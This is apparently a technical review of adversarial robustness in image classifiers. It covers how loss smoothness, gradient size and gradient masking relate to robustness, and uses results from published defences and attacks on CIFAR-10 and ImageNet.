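| CIFAR-10 accuracy | Ordinary training | CURE | Adversarial training |
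|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, clean images | 94.9% | 81.2% | 79.4% |
| ResNet-18, under PGD | 0.0% | 36.3% | 43.7% |
| Wide ResNet, clean images | 94.6% | 83.1% | 87.3% |
| Wide ResNet, under PGD | 0.0% | 41.4% | 45.8% |

CURE therefore gave most of the robustness of adversarial training without using adversarial examples. Gradient masking doesn't seem to explain the result. Running PGD for 100 steps lowered the Wide ResNet's accuracy only to 41.1%, and SPSA, an attack that uses loss values instead of gradients, was weaker, leaving it at 44.5%. These tests predate AutoAttack, which might have lowered the figures a little further.

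The experiment is good evidence that a flatter loss causes robustness, but it doesn't separate the effect of a straighter loss from the effect of shorter gradients. Halving the length of every gradient without changing its direction would cut the penalty to a quarter, although the loss would be no straighter relative to its slope. Some of CURE's benefit may therefore come from shorter gradients.

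### Local Lipschitz constants

In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) compared how much small changes to an image could alter the outputs of differently trained networks. The smoothest networks by this measure were also the most robust. They were trained with adversarial training, robust self-training (which adds unlabelled images) or TRADES, which trains for accuracy on clean images and penalises any change in the output under attack.

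All three methods did noticeably better on training images than on test images. Adding dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, narrowed this gap for TRADES and robust self-training and improved their accuracy, robustness and local smoothness on test images. Smoothness around training images therefore doesn't fully carry over to new ones, so a comparison of gradients should use test images.

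Yang and colleagues also asked whether a classifier could be both smooth and perfectly accurate. In CIFAR-10, any two training images from different classes differ by at least 0.212 in some pixel value, almost seven times the usual attack limit of 8/255. If classes are at least $2r$ apart, we can give each class $i$ the score

$$f_i(x) = \frac{\mathrm{dist}(x, \text{class } i)}{r}$$

and choose the class with the lowest score. No score changes by more than $1/r$ per unit of distance, and no attack within a distance $r$ can change a correct label. In principle, then, robustness needn't cost any accuracy on such data. Finding this classifier requires knowing where every possible image of each class lies, which training images don't reveal.

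This ideal classifier can still have erratic gradients. The ℓ∞ distance between two images is the largest difference in any one pixel value, so its gradient normally has a single nonzero entry. When a different pixel value becomes the one that differs most, the gradient turns by 90 degrees, so the cosine between the gradients before and after is zero even though the Lipschitz constant is still $1/r$. The limit of $1/r$ also does not cap the number of pieces in the boundary, so it is compatible with Kienitz and colleagues' proof that robustness can require extra pieces.

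### Smooth for the pixels, rough for the weights

When some papers describe the loss surface of adversarial training as rougher than that of ordinary training, they usually mean the loss as a function of the network's weights, which does not contradict the findings above. In *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training* (2020), Liu, Salzmann and colleagues found that this surface can be more irregular, which makes training harder. Durgule cites their result in a discussion of attack paths, but an attack changes the image while the weights stay fixed.

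A linear classifier can be rough in one space and perfectly smooth in the other. An ℓ∞ attack lowers its margin by $\varepsilon\lVert w \rVert_1$. Suppose one pixel value is on average 0.02 above its mean for one class and 0.02 below it for the other, and $\varepsilon$ is 0.031. If that pixel has weight $w$, it contributes

$$0.02\,w - 0.031\,|w|$$

to the average margin under attack. The slope of this expression is −0.011 for positive $w$ and 0.051 for negative $w$, so the training gradient jumps at $w = 0$. Ordinary training has a slope of 0.02 on both sides. But for any fixed weights, the input gradient of the margin is the same at every image, whichever way we trained the classifier.

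During training, the jump also pushes the weight towards zero from both sides, because any nonzero weight on this pixel would help the attacker more than the classifier.

### Penalising the length of the gradient

In a linear classifier, adversarial training acts as a penalty on large weights. Helland and VanHoudnos (2021), in *On the Human-Recognizability Phenomenon of Adversarially Trained Deep Image Classifiers*, derive a similar penalty for deep networks by treating the loss as linear within the attack limit. Training against ℓ∞ attacks then minimises roughly

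$$L(x, y) + \varepsilon\,\lVert \nabla_x L(x, y) \rVert_1 .$$

If the approximation were good enough, we could skip the attack and minimise this expression on clean images. Earlier attempts had disappointing results on large datasets, but Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, got it to work on ImageNet with a Swin Transformer. Under AutoAttack at 4/255, their network had 51.58% robust accuracy, compared with 56.12% for an adversarially trained one and zero for an undefended one. Training it took about 60% of the computation of adversarial training, and its clean accuracy was slightly higher (77.78% against 77.20%).

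Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues replaced the ReLU units in a ResNet-50 with GELU or SiLU, two similar functions without a kink, and found that the choice of activation function made a large difference.

| Activation | Gradient penalty, clean | Gradient penalty, AutoAttack | Adversarial training, clean | Adversarial training, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 16.94% | 6.82% | 59.46% | 31.60% |
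| GELU | 60.34% | 30.00% | 59.34% | 32.64% |
| SiLU | 61.84% | 30.58% | 60.58% | 33.40% |

To minimise the penalty, training has to differentiate the gradient. In a ReLU network, the gradient jumps wherever a unit switches on or off, and the computed derivative omits those jumps. The ReLU network's clean accuracy collapsed too, so the penalty seems to have made training fail altogether. Training does not necessarily fail with a weaker penalty or an easier dataset. On CIFAR-10, Helland and VanHoudnos trained a ResNet-18 with a gradient penalty and found it more robust than undefended networks but less robust than adversarially trained ones.

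Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues measured the gradients of published ImageNet networks. The average sum of absolute derivatives was 3,013 for an undefended ResNet-50 and 57 for an adversarially trained one. The corresponding averages were 3,892 and 37 for one size of Swin Transformer, and 2,408 and 34 for another. The adversarially trained networks thus had gradients about 50 to 100 times smaller.

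In another experiment, they trained a Swin Transformer so that the gradient of a class's logit would line up with a map of the edges in the image, which constrained the gradient's direction but not its length. The network reached 35.02% accuracy under AutoAttack, over 60% of the accuracy achieved with adversarial training. Noise barely moves the strong edges in a photograph, so gradients that follow them may also be more similar across noisy copies of an image, but they didn't measure this.

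### Smooth gradients that point the wrong way

Helland and VanHoudnos argue that in adversarial training, the ordinary loss orients the decision boundary and the gradient penalty smooths the classifier around the data. Orientation matters because equally smooth classifiers can have boundaries at different distances from the data. For example, if each class has one image, at $(1, 0)$ and $(-1, 0)$, linear classifiers with weights $(1, 0)$ and $(0.196, 0.981)$ both label the images correctly. Both weight vectors have length 1, so the classifiers are equally smooth by any measure that uses the margin gradient's length or steadiness. But the boundary is 1 away from each image in the first classifier and only 0.196 away in the second.

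Helland and VanHoudnos use defensive distillation, an early defence that later attacks broke, as their example of smoothing alone. The method trains one network with its logits divided by a high temperature, here 100, then trains a second network to reproduce the first one's softened probabilities. They trained a ResNet-18 this way on CIFAR-10 and attacked it with 50 steps of PGD and up to ten restarts. Its accuracy fell quickly to zero, much as an undefended network's did, while the accuracy of the adversarially trained networks declined slowly.

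The temperature alone can make a loss look smoother. In the earlier two-class linear example, with a weight vector of length 5 and a margin of 2, dividing the logits by 100 shortens the loss gradient from 0.60 to 0.025 without moving the boundary. Distillation also retrains the network, which can move the boundary, but nothing in the method makes it move away from the images.

They also trained a network using TRADES with a smoothness penalty weight of 10,000 instead of their usual 6. The network classified every image as a ship. Its output is about as smooth as possible and no attack can change it, but it is correct only on the 10% of CIFAR-10 images that show ships.

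These experiments were mainly meant to explain why perturbations of robust networks look like recognisable objects to people, and most of the evidence is pictures. Helland and VanHoudnos inferred the distilled network's smoothness from the high temperature. Even so, the ship classifier clearly shows that a smoothness reading means little without the clean accuracy.

### Gradients close to zero

Robust networks also tend to have sparser gradients, with most entries close to zero. Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with several ℓ∞ limits and five random seeds each, and examined published ResNet-50 networks for ImageNet. The gradients became sparser as the training limit rose. Even networks trained with a small limit had sparser gradients and a much smaller sum of absolute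 derivatives than ordinarily trained networks, with about the same clean accuracy.

One of their measures of sparsity is the share of entries below a fixed threshold. This share rises whenever the whole gradient shrinks, so it partly repeats the finding about length. The same problem affects a result from Wang and colleagues, who found that the gradient values of robust ImageNet classifiers cluster much more tightly around zero than those of ordinary ones. Hoyer sparsity, which Lunk and colleagues also used, avoids it:

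$$\frac{\sqrt{d} - \lVert g \rVert_1 / \lVert g \rVert_2}{\sqrt{d} - 1}.$$

The sparsity measure is 0 if all $d$ entries of the gradient $g$ have the same size and 1 if only one entry is nonzero, whatever the gradient's length. It also rose with the perturbation limit used in ℓ∞ adversarial training, so the gradients became sparser as well as shorter. Training against ℓ2 attacks did not raise it.

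The difference between the two kinds of training makes sense because an ℓ∞ attack can change every pixel value at once. If all 3,072 entries of a CIFAR-10 gradient are equal, the sum of their absolute values is 55 times the gradient's Euclidean length. If only 100 entries are nonzero and equal, the sum is 10 times the length. To a first approximation, an ℓ∞ attack is therefore 5.5 times weaker on a sparse gradient of the same length, while an ℓ2 attack is equally strong on both. Likewise, in the linear example, training against an ℓ∞ attack drives the weight of an unhelpful pixel to exactly zero.

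Lunk and colleagues proved a version of this for ReLU networks with one hidden layer, trained with a close relative of adversarial training. As the numbers of images and neurons grow and the attack limit shrinks to zero at suitable rates, the trained networks approach a classifier that is as accurate as possible. Among all equally accurate classifiers, this one minimises the average sum of absolute derivatives plus a measure of the network's complexity. The theorem doesn't cover deep networks or limits as large as 8/255, although the experiments show the same trend in those cases.

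They also plotted the boundary itself for a two-dimensional toy problem. The data included a region where both classes were equally likely, so no boundary through it was more accurate than another. Ordinary training produced a highly oscillating boundary that followed individual training points, while adversarial training produced a simpler one with stretches parallel to the axes. In this problem, the model with smaller, sparser gradients did have a simpler boundary.

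However, sparse gradients aren't necessarily steady. The ideal distance-based classifier has the sparsest gradients possible, and they can turn by 90 degrees between neighbouring points.

### Agreement between attack steps

Durgule measured steadiness more directly, by taking the cosine between gradients at successive PGD steps. Durgule trained three versions of a small network with two convolutional layers on Fashion-MNIST, a set of 28 × 28-pixel greyscale images of clothing. One version had ordinary training, and the other two had adversarial training with ℓ∞ limits of 0.1 and 0.2. For each version, Durgule recorded a 20-step attack on 3,000 images that the network had classified correctly. Durgule measured robust accuracy separately, using attacks with three restarts on all 10,000 test images.

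| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at 0.1 | Robust accuracy at 0.2 | Cosine at the first step, attack at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.61% | 0% | 0% | "Moderate" |
| Adversarial, 0.1 | 86.02% | 72.98% | 8.35% | 0.758 ± 0.208 |
| Adversarial, 0.2 | 84.43% | 75.26% | 68.24% | 0.198 ± 0.300 |

The figures after ± are standard deviations between images. The two adversarially trained networks had similar loss curves, with average final losses of 0.388 and 0.440, but their robust accuracies at 0.2 differed by almost 60 percentage points. Durgule therefore concludes that loss curves don't reliably indicate how robust a network is.

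But the loss curves come from attacks at 0.1, where the two networks' robust accuracies differ by only 2.3 points, so we should expect similar losses. A fair test of Durgule's conclusion would compare loss curves from attacks at 0.2.

The cosine result still holds after this correction. At a limit of 0.1, the two networks were about equally robust, but the first-step gradients agreed well in one and hardly at all in the other. High agreement is therefore not necessary for robustness, even when we measure both at the same limit. The experiment doesn't show that low agreement goes with greater robustness, because the large gap in accuracy appears only at 0.2.

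Durgule suggests that training at 0.2 flattened the loss over a wider region, so the attack took longer to find a consistent uphill direction. This is plausible because tiny irregularities can determine the gradient's direction on a nearly flat surface, and the cosine gives a very short gradient as much weight as a long one. Recording gradient lengths as well would test this explanation. This network's gradients agreed more later in the attack, but that could be partly because pixels reached the attack limit, after which the image hardly changes.

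Durgule's preferred measure is the number of steps before the label changes. It certainly separates the undefended network, which typically failed at the first step, from the other two. Those two are harder to tell apart, although the measure is said to separate all three networks most clearly. Dividing robust by clean accuracy suggests that about 85% of correctly classified images in one network and 89% in the other kept their label throughout the attack, so the step count can distinguish these two networks mainly by when the remaining 11% to 15% failed.

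The experiment used one small network design and three random seeds, so the exact cosines may not carry over to other classifiers. But it still provides a clear counterexample to the idea that a robust network must have steady gradients along an attack.

### A smoother loss for faster training

You and Lee worked on a cheaper form of adversarial training that usually generates each perturbed image in a single step. They replaced its loss with an upper bound. Cross-entropy is a convex function of the logits, and its curvature with respect to them never exceeds 1/2. If $f$ is the vector of logits and $\Delta = f(x+\delta) - f(x)$ is its change under attack, the loss at the perturbed image is therefore at most

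$$L(f(x)) + \Delta^\top \nabla_f L(f(x)) + \tfrac{1}{4}\lVert \Delta \rVert_2^2 .$$

Minimising this bound rewards accuracy on the clean image and penalises changes in the logits. When You and Lee added the bound to nine existing training methods for a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, the average largest Hessian eigenvalue was generally smaller than without it.

Robustness usually improved too. Using the bound throughout training raised accuracy under AutoAttack by 1.4 to 4.3 percentage points for six methods and changed it by at most 0.1 points for two. It lowered accuracy from 43.34% to 38.48% for FGSM-RS, a one-step method with a random start. You and Lee suggest that FGSM-RS often produces poor adversarial examples and that the new loss therefore smoothed the wrong regions. Clean accuracy fell for all nine methods.

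The smaller eigenvalues may reflect steepness more than ripples. Away from its kinks, a ReLU network's Hessian depends only on the class probabilities and how steeply the logits change, and the bound directly penalises changes in the logits.

### Can smoothness rank defended classifiers?

Most of these measures work well for distinguishing classifiers with a trained defence from undefended ones, because the differences are so large, but choosing between two defended classifiers is harder.

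| Defended classifiers compared | Smoothness | Robust accuracy | Was the smoother one more robust? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three adversarially trained ImageNet networks (Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues) | Gradient size 57, 37 and 34 | 35.0%, 56.2% and 59.6% | Yes |
| Gradient penalty and adversarial training, same architecture (Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues) | Gradients slightly smaller with the penalty | 52.5% and 56.1% | No |
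| CURE and adversarial training (Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues) | Very similar curvature | 36.3% and 43.7% | No clear difference in smoothness |
| Training at 0.1 and at 0.2, attack at 0.1 (Durgule) | Cosine 0.758 and 0.198 | 73.0% and 75.3% | No |
| Nine methods with and without the upper bound (You and Lee) | Eigenvalues generally smaller with it | Clearly higher for six, lower for one | Usually |

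The three networks in the first row differ in architecture, size and training recipe, any of which could affect both columns and so produce the apparently perfect ranking. In the second row, the architecture is the same and the order reverses. That row uses a stronger gradient penalty than the network with 51.58%. The CURE comparison is looser because the curvature figures come from a fine-tuned network, while the robust accuracy comes from Mądry and colleagues' own network.

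The measures can separate networks with trained defences from undefended ones, but they don't reliably rank the defences. None of these comparisons used the mean resultant length $R$ or the average cosine $c$ at noisy copies. Durgule's cosine is the most similar measure, but it may not separate the two groups, because the undefended network's agreement at the first step was "moderate", which is probably higher than the 0.198 of the network trained at 0.2.

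Gradients can also be smaller on images that resist attack than on other images within the same robust network. In the adversarially trained Swin Transformer with 56.2% robust accuracy, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues found an average gradient size of 11 on images where a 10-step PGD attack failed and 76 where it succeeded. The same pattern in an undefended network can be misleading. PGD failed on about 25 of 10,000 images against the undefended ResNet-50, and the average gradient size on those images was 0.03. AutoAttack reduced the same network's accuracy to zero, so the tiny gradients had probably kept PGD from finding adversarial examples.

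## Why can gradient masking look either rough or smooth?

An attack such as PGD needs gradients that are large enough for a computer to represent and that still point toward higher loss after each step. Gradient masking can remove either property. The loss looks rough when gradients change direction from point to point, and smooth when they are close to zero or all point the same wrong way.

Athalye and colleagues divided gradient masking in published defences into three kinds: shattered gradients, stochastic gradients, and vanishing or exploding gradients. In all three, the design of the defence causes the masking. Networks can also learn to mask their gradients during training, as in catastrophic overfitting, the best-known case.

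### Shattered gradients

For Athalye and colleagues, a gradient is shattered if it doesn't exist or is wrong, either because the defence contains a step without a useful derivative or because of numerical errors. (Balduzzi and colleagues used the word more narrowly, for gradients that look like white noise.)

One defence of this kind, thermometer encoding, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. The row changes only when the pixel value crosses a level, so the exact gradient is zero almost everywhere, and $R$ and $q$ are undefined. Without adversarial training, a CIFAR-10 network with this encoding kept 50% accuracy under an attack designed for such encodings. When Athalye and colleagues computed the gradient as if each digit changed gradually, accuracy fell to zero.

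A gradient can also exist almost everywhere but change abruptly. The defence k-winners-take-all, or k-WTA, replaces the ReLU units in a layer with a rule that keeps the $k$ largest values and sets the rest to zero. Suppose $k = 1$, a layer has two units with values $0.5 + x$ and $0.5 - x$, and the next layer multiplies the first by 1 and the second by 2 and adds the results to get a score. The score is $1 - 2x$ when $x$ is negative and $0.5 + x$ when $x$ is positive. As $x$ increases past 0, the score drops from 1 to 0.5 and its slope changes from −2 to 1.

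About half of the noisy copies around that point have a slope of −2 and half have a slope of 1, so $R$ is close to zero if there are many copies. The average slope is −0.5, but the blurred score has a slope of about −4.5 when $\sigma = 0.05$. The average badly understates the overall trend because it leaves out the drop.

### How much robustness comes from roughness?

Eustratiadis and colleagues tested whether a rough loss could make a defence look robust. They attacked k-WTA and Anti-Adversaries, two deterministic defences that make the loss jump. Anti-Adversaries puts an extra layer in front of a trained network. They used PGD on ResNet-18 networks with a perturbation limit of 8/255, averaging each gradient over 16 nearby images.

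| Attack on CIFAR-10 | Gradients per image | k-WTA accuracy | Anti-Adversaries accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 10 steps | 10 | 58.0% | 63.2% |
| PGD, 10 steps, averaged gradients | 160 | 33.1% | 43.9% |
| PGD, 100 steps | 100 | 48.2% | 43.6% |
| PGD, 100 steps, averaged gradients | 1,600 | 30.7% | 25.9% |

Averaging lowered accuracy by 24.9 points for k-WTA and 19.3 points for Anti-Adversaries under 10-step PGD. But averaging also used 16 times as many gradients. The main comparison doesn't control for this, though the 100-step attack offers a rough check.

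For k-WTA, the check supports the explanation that roughness was the obstacle. An ordinary attack with 100 gradients left accuracy at 48.2%, so it would have to remove another 15 points with 60 more gradients to match the averaged attack. For Anti-Adversaries, the ordinary 100-step attack did slightly better than the averaged attack while using fewer gradients, so extra computation could explain the whole drop from 63.2% to 43.9%. Averaging lowered accuracy much further at 100 steps, but this took 1,600 gradients, and no ordinary attack in the comparison used that many.

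The other four defences, including parametric noise injection, were randomised. For three of them, averaging gradients over 16 runs on the same image and averaging over 16 nearby images gave accuracies less than a percentage point apart. For the fourth, the attack was slightly weaker when it averaged over nearby images, leaving 61.1% accuracy instead of 58.4%. Each nearby image also got a fresh run of the defence, so this attack averaged over both sources of variation but gained nothing. With only 16 samples, the defence's randomness seems to have been a bigger problem for the attack than variation between nearby images.

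All six defences had rough loss surfaces, so the experiments don't show how much the same averaging would help against a defence with a smooth one. Comparing the two would help separate the effect of roughness from the general benefit of a stronger attack.

Roughness can also weaken attacks that don't use the model's gradients. ZOO, one such attack, estimates slopes by comparing the model's outputs at nearby points, and smoothing those estimates lowered k-WTA's accuracy from 70.2% to 64.5%.

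### Scatter from the defence's own randomness

Stochastic gradients come from randomised defences. For example, stochastic activation pruning randomly switches off units in each layer. Its designers had tested it with a single gradient step. Athalye and colleagues added up the gradients from ten runs at each step of a longer attack, and CIFAR-10 accuracy fell to zero at a perturbation limit of 0.031.

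A simple model shows why ten runs can be enough. Suppose each run's gradient is the sum of a fixed vector of length 1 and an independent random vector of length 3. In high dimensions, the gradients from two runs have a cosine similarity of about 0.1, so they look almost unrelated. A single gradient is about 72 degrees away from the fixed vector, but the average of ten is only about 44 degrees away.

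A smoothed-gradient curve for this defence would stay at $c \approx 0.1$ throughout the attack, even if the underlying loss were perfectly linear and $\sigma = 0$.

A more recent defence, Ensemble Everything Everywhere, combines randomness with other sources of masking. It adds noise to copies of the image at several resolutions and takes predictions from several layers of the network. A rule called CrossMax then rescales these predictions and keeps the third-highest score for each class.

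Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, plotted a two-dimensional slice of the defense's loss and found very large spikes. When they used the same random choices at every point, the surface became much smoother but still had a significant local minimum. Averaging the loss over many runs revealed a stable overall shape with small spikes.

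Their attacks on 100 CIFAR-10 images show how much each source of masking mattered. (These are corrected figures, because a bug in the first version allowed perturbations that were too large.)

| Attack at 8/255 | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 61.8% |
| PGD, 500 steps | 54.0% |
| Same, with images designed on a version without CrossMax | 32.6% |
| Same, with gradients averaged over random runs | 27.5% |
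| Same, with a different loss and more steps and runs | 11.3% |

Randomness caused most of the visible spikes, but avoiding CrossMax lowered accuracy by 21 points, while the first round of averaging lowered it by only 5. These figures depend on the order of the changes, and the last row includes more averaging. Even so, a measurement that corrected only for randomness would have missed an important part of the masking. CrossMax probably interferes with the gradient because each class score depends on a few selected predictions, and a small change to the image can change which ones CrossMax selects.

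The defence had also seemed trustworthy because changing an image along its gradients could produce recognisable features of another class. Zhang and colleagues concluded that such gradients do not guarantee robustness.

### Equally rough, but not equally robust

Two defended classifiers can have similar loss surfaces and very different robust accuracies. *Keep It Real* (Räber, Aczel et al., 2025) studied defences that compress and reconstruct an image before classifying it. One compression model, CRDR, lets the user adjust how realistic the reconstruction looks. The standard deviation of the loss over a slice was 0.0544 for the plain classifier, 0.3343 for CRDR with low realism and 0.3156 for CRDR with high realism.

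| ResNet-50 on ImageNet | CRDR, low realism | CRDR, high realism |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the loss | 0.3343 | 0.3156 |
| Clean accuracy | 46.14% | 62.02% |
| 10-step PGD at 4/255 | 16.24% | 36.10% |
| 400-step PGD at 4/255 | 7.68% | 19.22% |

Räber and colleagues concluded that realism itself makes the defence more robust. Part of the difference comes from clean accuracy, but the high-realism version also kept 31% of its correct answers under the longer attack, compared with 17% for the other version. If the standard deviation is a fair measure of roughness, roughness doesn't explain this gap.

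The standard deviation of the loss may not be a fair measure of roughness, since it is also large when the loss is steep but straight. The gap between short and long attacks gives separate evidence of masking. For both versions, accuracy under 10-step PGD was about twice the accuracy after 400 steps. Accuracy was still falling slowly between 200 and 400 steps, so even the 400-step figures may be too high.

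Another compression model, Hyperprior, had gradients that were useless to an attacker. After a 400-step attack at 4/255, its accuracy was 78.92% with the real gradients and 79.22% with random vectors instead. An attack using gradients from a second network, trained to imitate the compression, reduced accuracy to 0.98%. The smoothness of the real gradients would therefore not indicate how robust this defence is.

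### A loss that rises and then falls

A network training on FGSM examples can suddenly lose accuracy under PGD, a failure called catastrophic overfitting. *SORA* (2026) reports that accuracy under FGSM rises rapidly when this happens.

*Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Single-step Adversarial Training* (Kim, Lee and Lee, 2021) attributes catastrophic overfitting to training with only the largest allowed perturbation. The network can learn to classify the image at the end of the FGSM step correctly while misclassifying images along the way. Suppose the loss rises steadily from 0 to 5 over the first fifth of the step, then falls back to 0 by the end. Extrapolating from the gradient at the original image gives a loss of 25 at the end of the step, but the actual loss there is 0, so FGSM training has nothing to correct.

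Measurements show this shape in real networks. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) reports that accuracy was lowest at about 20% of the FGSM step and then rose again. In *Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size* (2022), the loss peaked in the middle of the allowed range. In the same paper, networks trained on the CIFAR-10 images with the longest gradients developed catastrophic overfitting at smaller FGSM steps than networks trained on images with shorter gradients.

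On the example loss, PGD with a limit of 8/255 and steps of 2/255 would pass the peak on its first step. The next gradient would point backwards, so the cosine between the two gradients would be −1. This roughness comes with a real change in the decision boundary, because a straight line from the image now enters the wrong class and leaves it again. With k-WTA, by contrast, the gradient can be erratic even where the label stays the same.

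The peak may appear only after the network has lost its robustness. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* tracked one network batch by batch. From batch 140 to batch 392, another attack needed increasingly many iterations, but the adversarial perturbations it found kept getting smaller. At two points in this period, no perturbation along the FGSM direction had any effect. Accuracy at 20% of the FGSM step began to fall, and a new boundary began to form around the perturbed images, only after batch 392, when accuracy under PGD was already zero.

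*Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* reports a more detailed comparison on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, including a second copy of the network whose weights were a running average of the first's. The figures for the ordinary weights come from two checkpoints 100 batches apart.

| Measurement | Before the collapse | After the collapse | Running average of the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
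| Accuracy on clean images | 73% | 80% | – |
| Accuracy under 10-step PGD | 44% | 11% | 44% to 46% |
| Cosine between the FGSM and PGD directions | 0.82 | 0.00 | 0.75 to 0.83 |

The two copies came from the same training run, so the fall in the cosine is closely tied to the collapse. In three runs with more frequent measurements, the cosine fell from 0.79 to 0.32 over the 200 to 300 batches before accuracy under PGD dropped. A weak attack, PGD with three steps of 2/255, did not reveal the collapse, because accuracy under it rose to 86%.

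### Gradients that vanish or explode

Some defences run an image through a long series of repeated calculations before classifying it. The chain rule multiplies the derivatives of all these steps, so the gradient can become extremely small or extremely large.

For a one-dimensional example, take a purifier that repeats the calculation

$$u \leftarrow 1.5u - 0.5u^3$$

ten times. It moves values between 0 and 1 towards 1, and values between −1 and 0 towards −1. The classifier then decides the label from the sign of the result. At $u = 0.1$, the derivative of the whole purifier is about 0.00000001, but at the boundary, $u = 0$, it is 58.

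With $\sigma = 0.02$, the gradients at nearly all noisy copies of $u = 0.1$ point the same way, so $R$ and $q$ are both 1 and the loss looks perfectly smooth. After a few more repetitions, rounding makes nearly all of the gradients exactly zero and both measures become undefined, although the boundary is still only 0.1 away.

PixelDefend, another defence that Athalye and colleagues broke, uses a generative model to move an image towards a more probable one. Its designers had reported 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and thought it too difficult to compute gradients through the whole process. An attack using approximate gradients reduced this accuracy to 9%.

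Gradients can vanish without any defence. Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Busting the Paper Ballot*, trained classifiers to decide whether a voter had filled in a bubble on a ballot. For one image, the ResNet-20's two logits were 49.218 and −48.582. The computer rounded the probabilities to exactly 1 and 0, which matched the correct label, so the cross-entropy gradient was zero. A similar-looking image with logits of 18.516 and −18.059 had a nonzero gradient.

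When trained only on clearly empty or filled bubbles, this ResNet-20 gave a zero gradient at the first step of PGD for all 1,000 such images in one test. Mahmood and colleagues compared attacks that use the cross-entropy loss with attacks that use the score margin, which avoids the rounding problem. They also tested a ResNet-20 trained on both clear and ambiguous marks.

| Training images | Loss used in the attack | Accuracy at 4/255 | Accuracy at 16/255 | Accuracy at 255/255 |
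|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear bubbles only | Cross-entropy | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Clear bubbles only | Score margin | 100% | 99.5% | 0% |
| Clear bubbles and ambiguous marks | Cross-entropy | 16.8% | 64.7% | 64.4% |
| Clear bubbles and ambiguous marks | Score margin | 0% | 0% | 0% |

At 255/255, an attacker can turn any image into any other, so a classifier that tells empty bubbles from filled ones cannot be 100% accurate under attack. At 4/255 and 16/255, the first network resisted the stronger attack almost completely. The second network had no robustness at 4/255, and the cross-entropy attack revealed only part of this failure. A zero gradient can therefore occur in either a robust classifier or a fragile one.

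### Flat only near the image

Training can also flatten the loss around an image without removing nearby adversarial examples. *Guidance Through Surrogate* (Naseer, Khan and colleagues, 2022) showed this with label smoothing, which trains a network to be less certain of the true class. At the strongest setting, the target probability was 25% for the true class and about 8.3% for each of the nine others. A network that meets these targets exactly has a score margin of only $\ln 3 \approx 1.1$ at every training image.

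One experiment combined label smoothing with large random perturbations and FGSM training on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18. The random perturbations probably encourage the network to give the same modest margin throughout a small neighbourhood of each input, so its gradient there contains little information about the decision boundary. The network's accuracy under 20-step PGD was zero without label smoothing and rose to about 75% as the smoothing was increased.

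Naseer and colleagues attribute the increase to gradient masking. The effect became much weaker when they trained with a ten-step attack, which suggests that label smoothing masks gradients mainly when combined with one-step training. They also argue that Athalye and colleagues' three kinds don't cover this case, because the loss surface hides the useful directions and nothing in the network is random or non-differentiable.

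### A steady gradient that points the wrong way

Some attackers can see only the probabilities a model returns, so they must estimate the gradient or search at random. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues, 2026) introduces the Gradient Confusion Defense, which changes the returned probabilities so that the gradient such an attacker would infer points away from the true one. The most likely class stays the same, so the decision boundary doesn't move.

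Javeri and colleagues tracked the angle between the defended and undefended gradient directions on 10 CIFAR-10 images over 100 iterations of Square Attack, a random search. The average angle stayed at about 25 to 28 degrees. With AAA, an earlier defence that also changes the returned scores, the angle settled at about 8 to 10 degrees.

Averaging can't correct an error that is the same everywhere. If every gradient near an image were wrong by the same 27 degrees, $R$ would be exactly 1 and the smoothed gradient would still be wrong by 27 degrees. Repeated runs wouldn't help, because the defence isn't random. Javeri and colleagues could detect the error from the angle only because they could compare the gradient with the undefended network's.

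An angle of 27 degrees also seems too small to explain the defence's effect on its own. On a linear loss, a step 27 degrees away from the true gradient would still make 89% of the progress of a step along it. For very small random steps, an attacker would misjudge whether the step helped about 15% of the time ($27/180$). Yet the success rate of the ℓ2 version of Square Attack, limited to 1,000 queries per image, fell from 87.76% to 4.15%. Javeri and colleagues acknowledge that the angles don't prove what caused the fall. Square Attack takes larger steps, so other changes to the scores may matter more.

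The defence does not protect against someone with access to the network itself, because they can take gradients before the defence alters the probabilities. One classifier can therefore have two sets of gradients that differ in smoothness for the same decision boundary.

### What each pattern permits

The table lists what follows from common patterns in a smoothed-gradient curve when there are enough noisy copies and no other evidence.

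| Pattern | Possible causes | Permissible reading |
|---|---|---|
| Gradients disagree even with $\sigma = 0$ | Randomness in the defence | One run is a poor guide to the average loss, which may itself be smooth or rough |
| Gradients disagree only with noise added | k-WTA, catastrophic overfitting, or a nearly flat loss in a robust network | One gradient is a poor guide at this distance, so a short attack may overstate robustness |
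| The gradient reverses after the first step | A loss peak inside the attack limit, or a step that is too long | Accuracy under a one-step attack is unreliable |
| Gradients are exactly zero | Rounding, a staircase function or a saturated purifier | None, for either smoothness or robustness |
| Gradients are short and agree | Adversarial training, label smoothing, high confidence or a purifier | The loss changes little at the sampled points, but a boundary may still be close |
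| Gradients are long and agree | An almost linear loss, or a defence that shifts every gradient the same way | The direction is consistent, but it may be wrong and the margin may be small |

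## How well do gradient measures detect masking?

Athalye and colleagues noticed that masked classifiers often behave in ways that make little sense if an attack is working properly. Researchers have turned these behaviours into a checklist. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, list five warning signs:

- One-step attacks succeed more often than iterative ones.
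- Black-box attacks, which can't use the network's gradients, succeed more often than white-box attacks, which can.
- Attacks with no perturbation limit sometimes fail.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss.
- Raising the perturbation limit doesn't raise the success rate.

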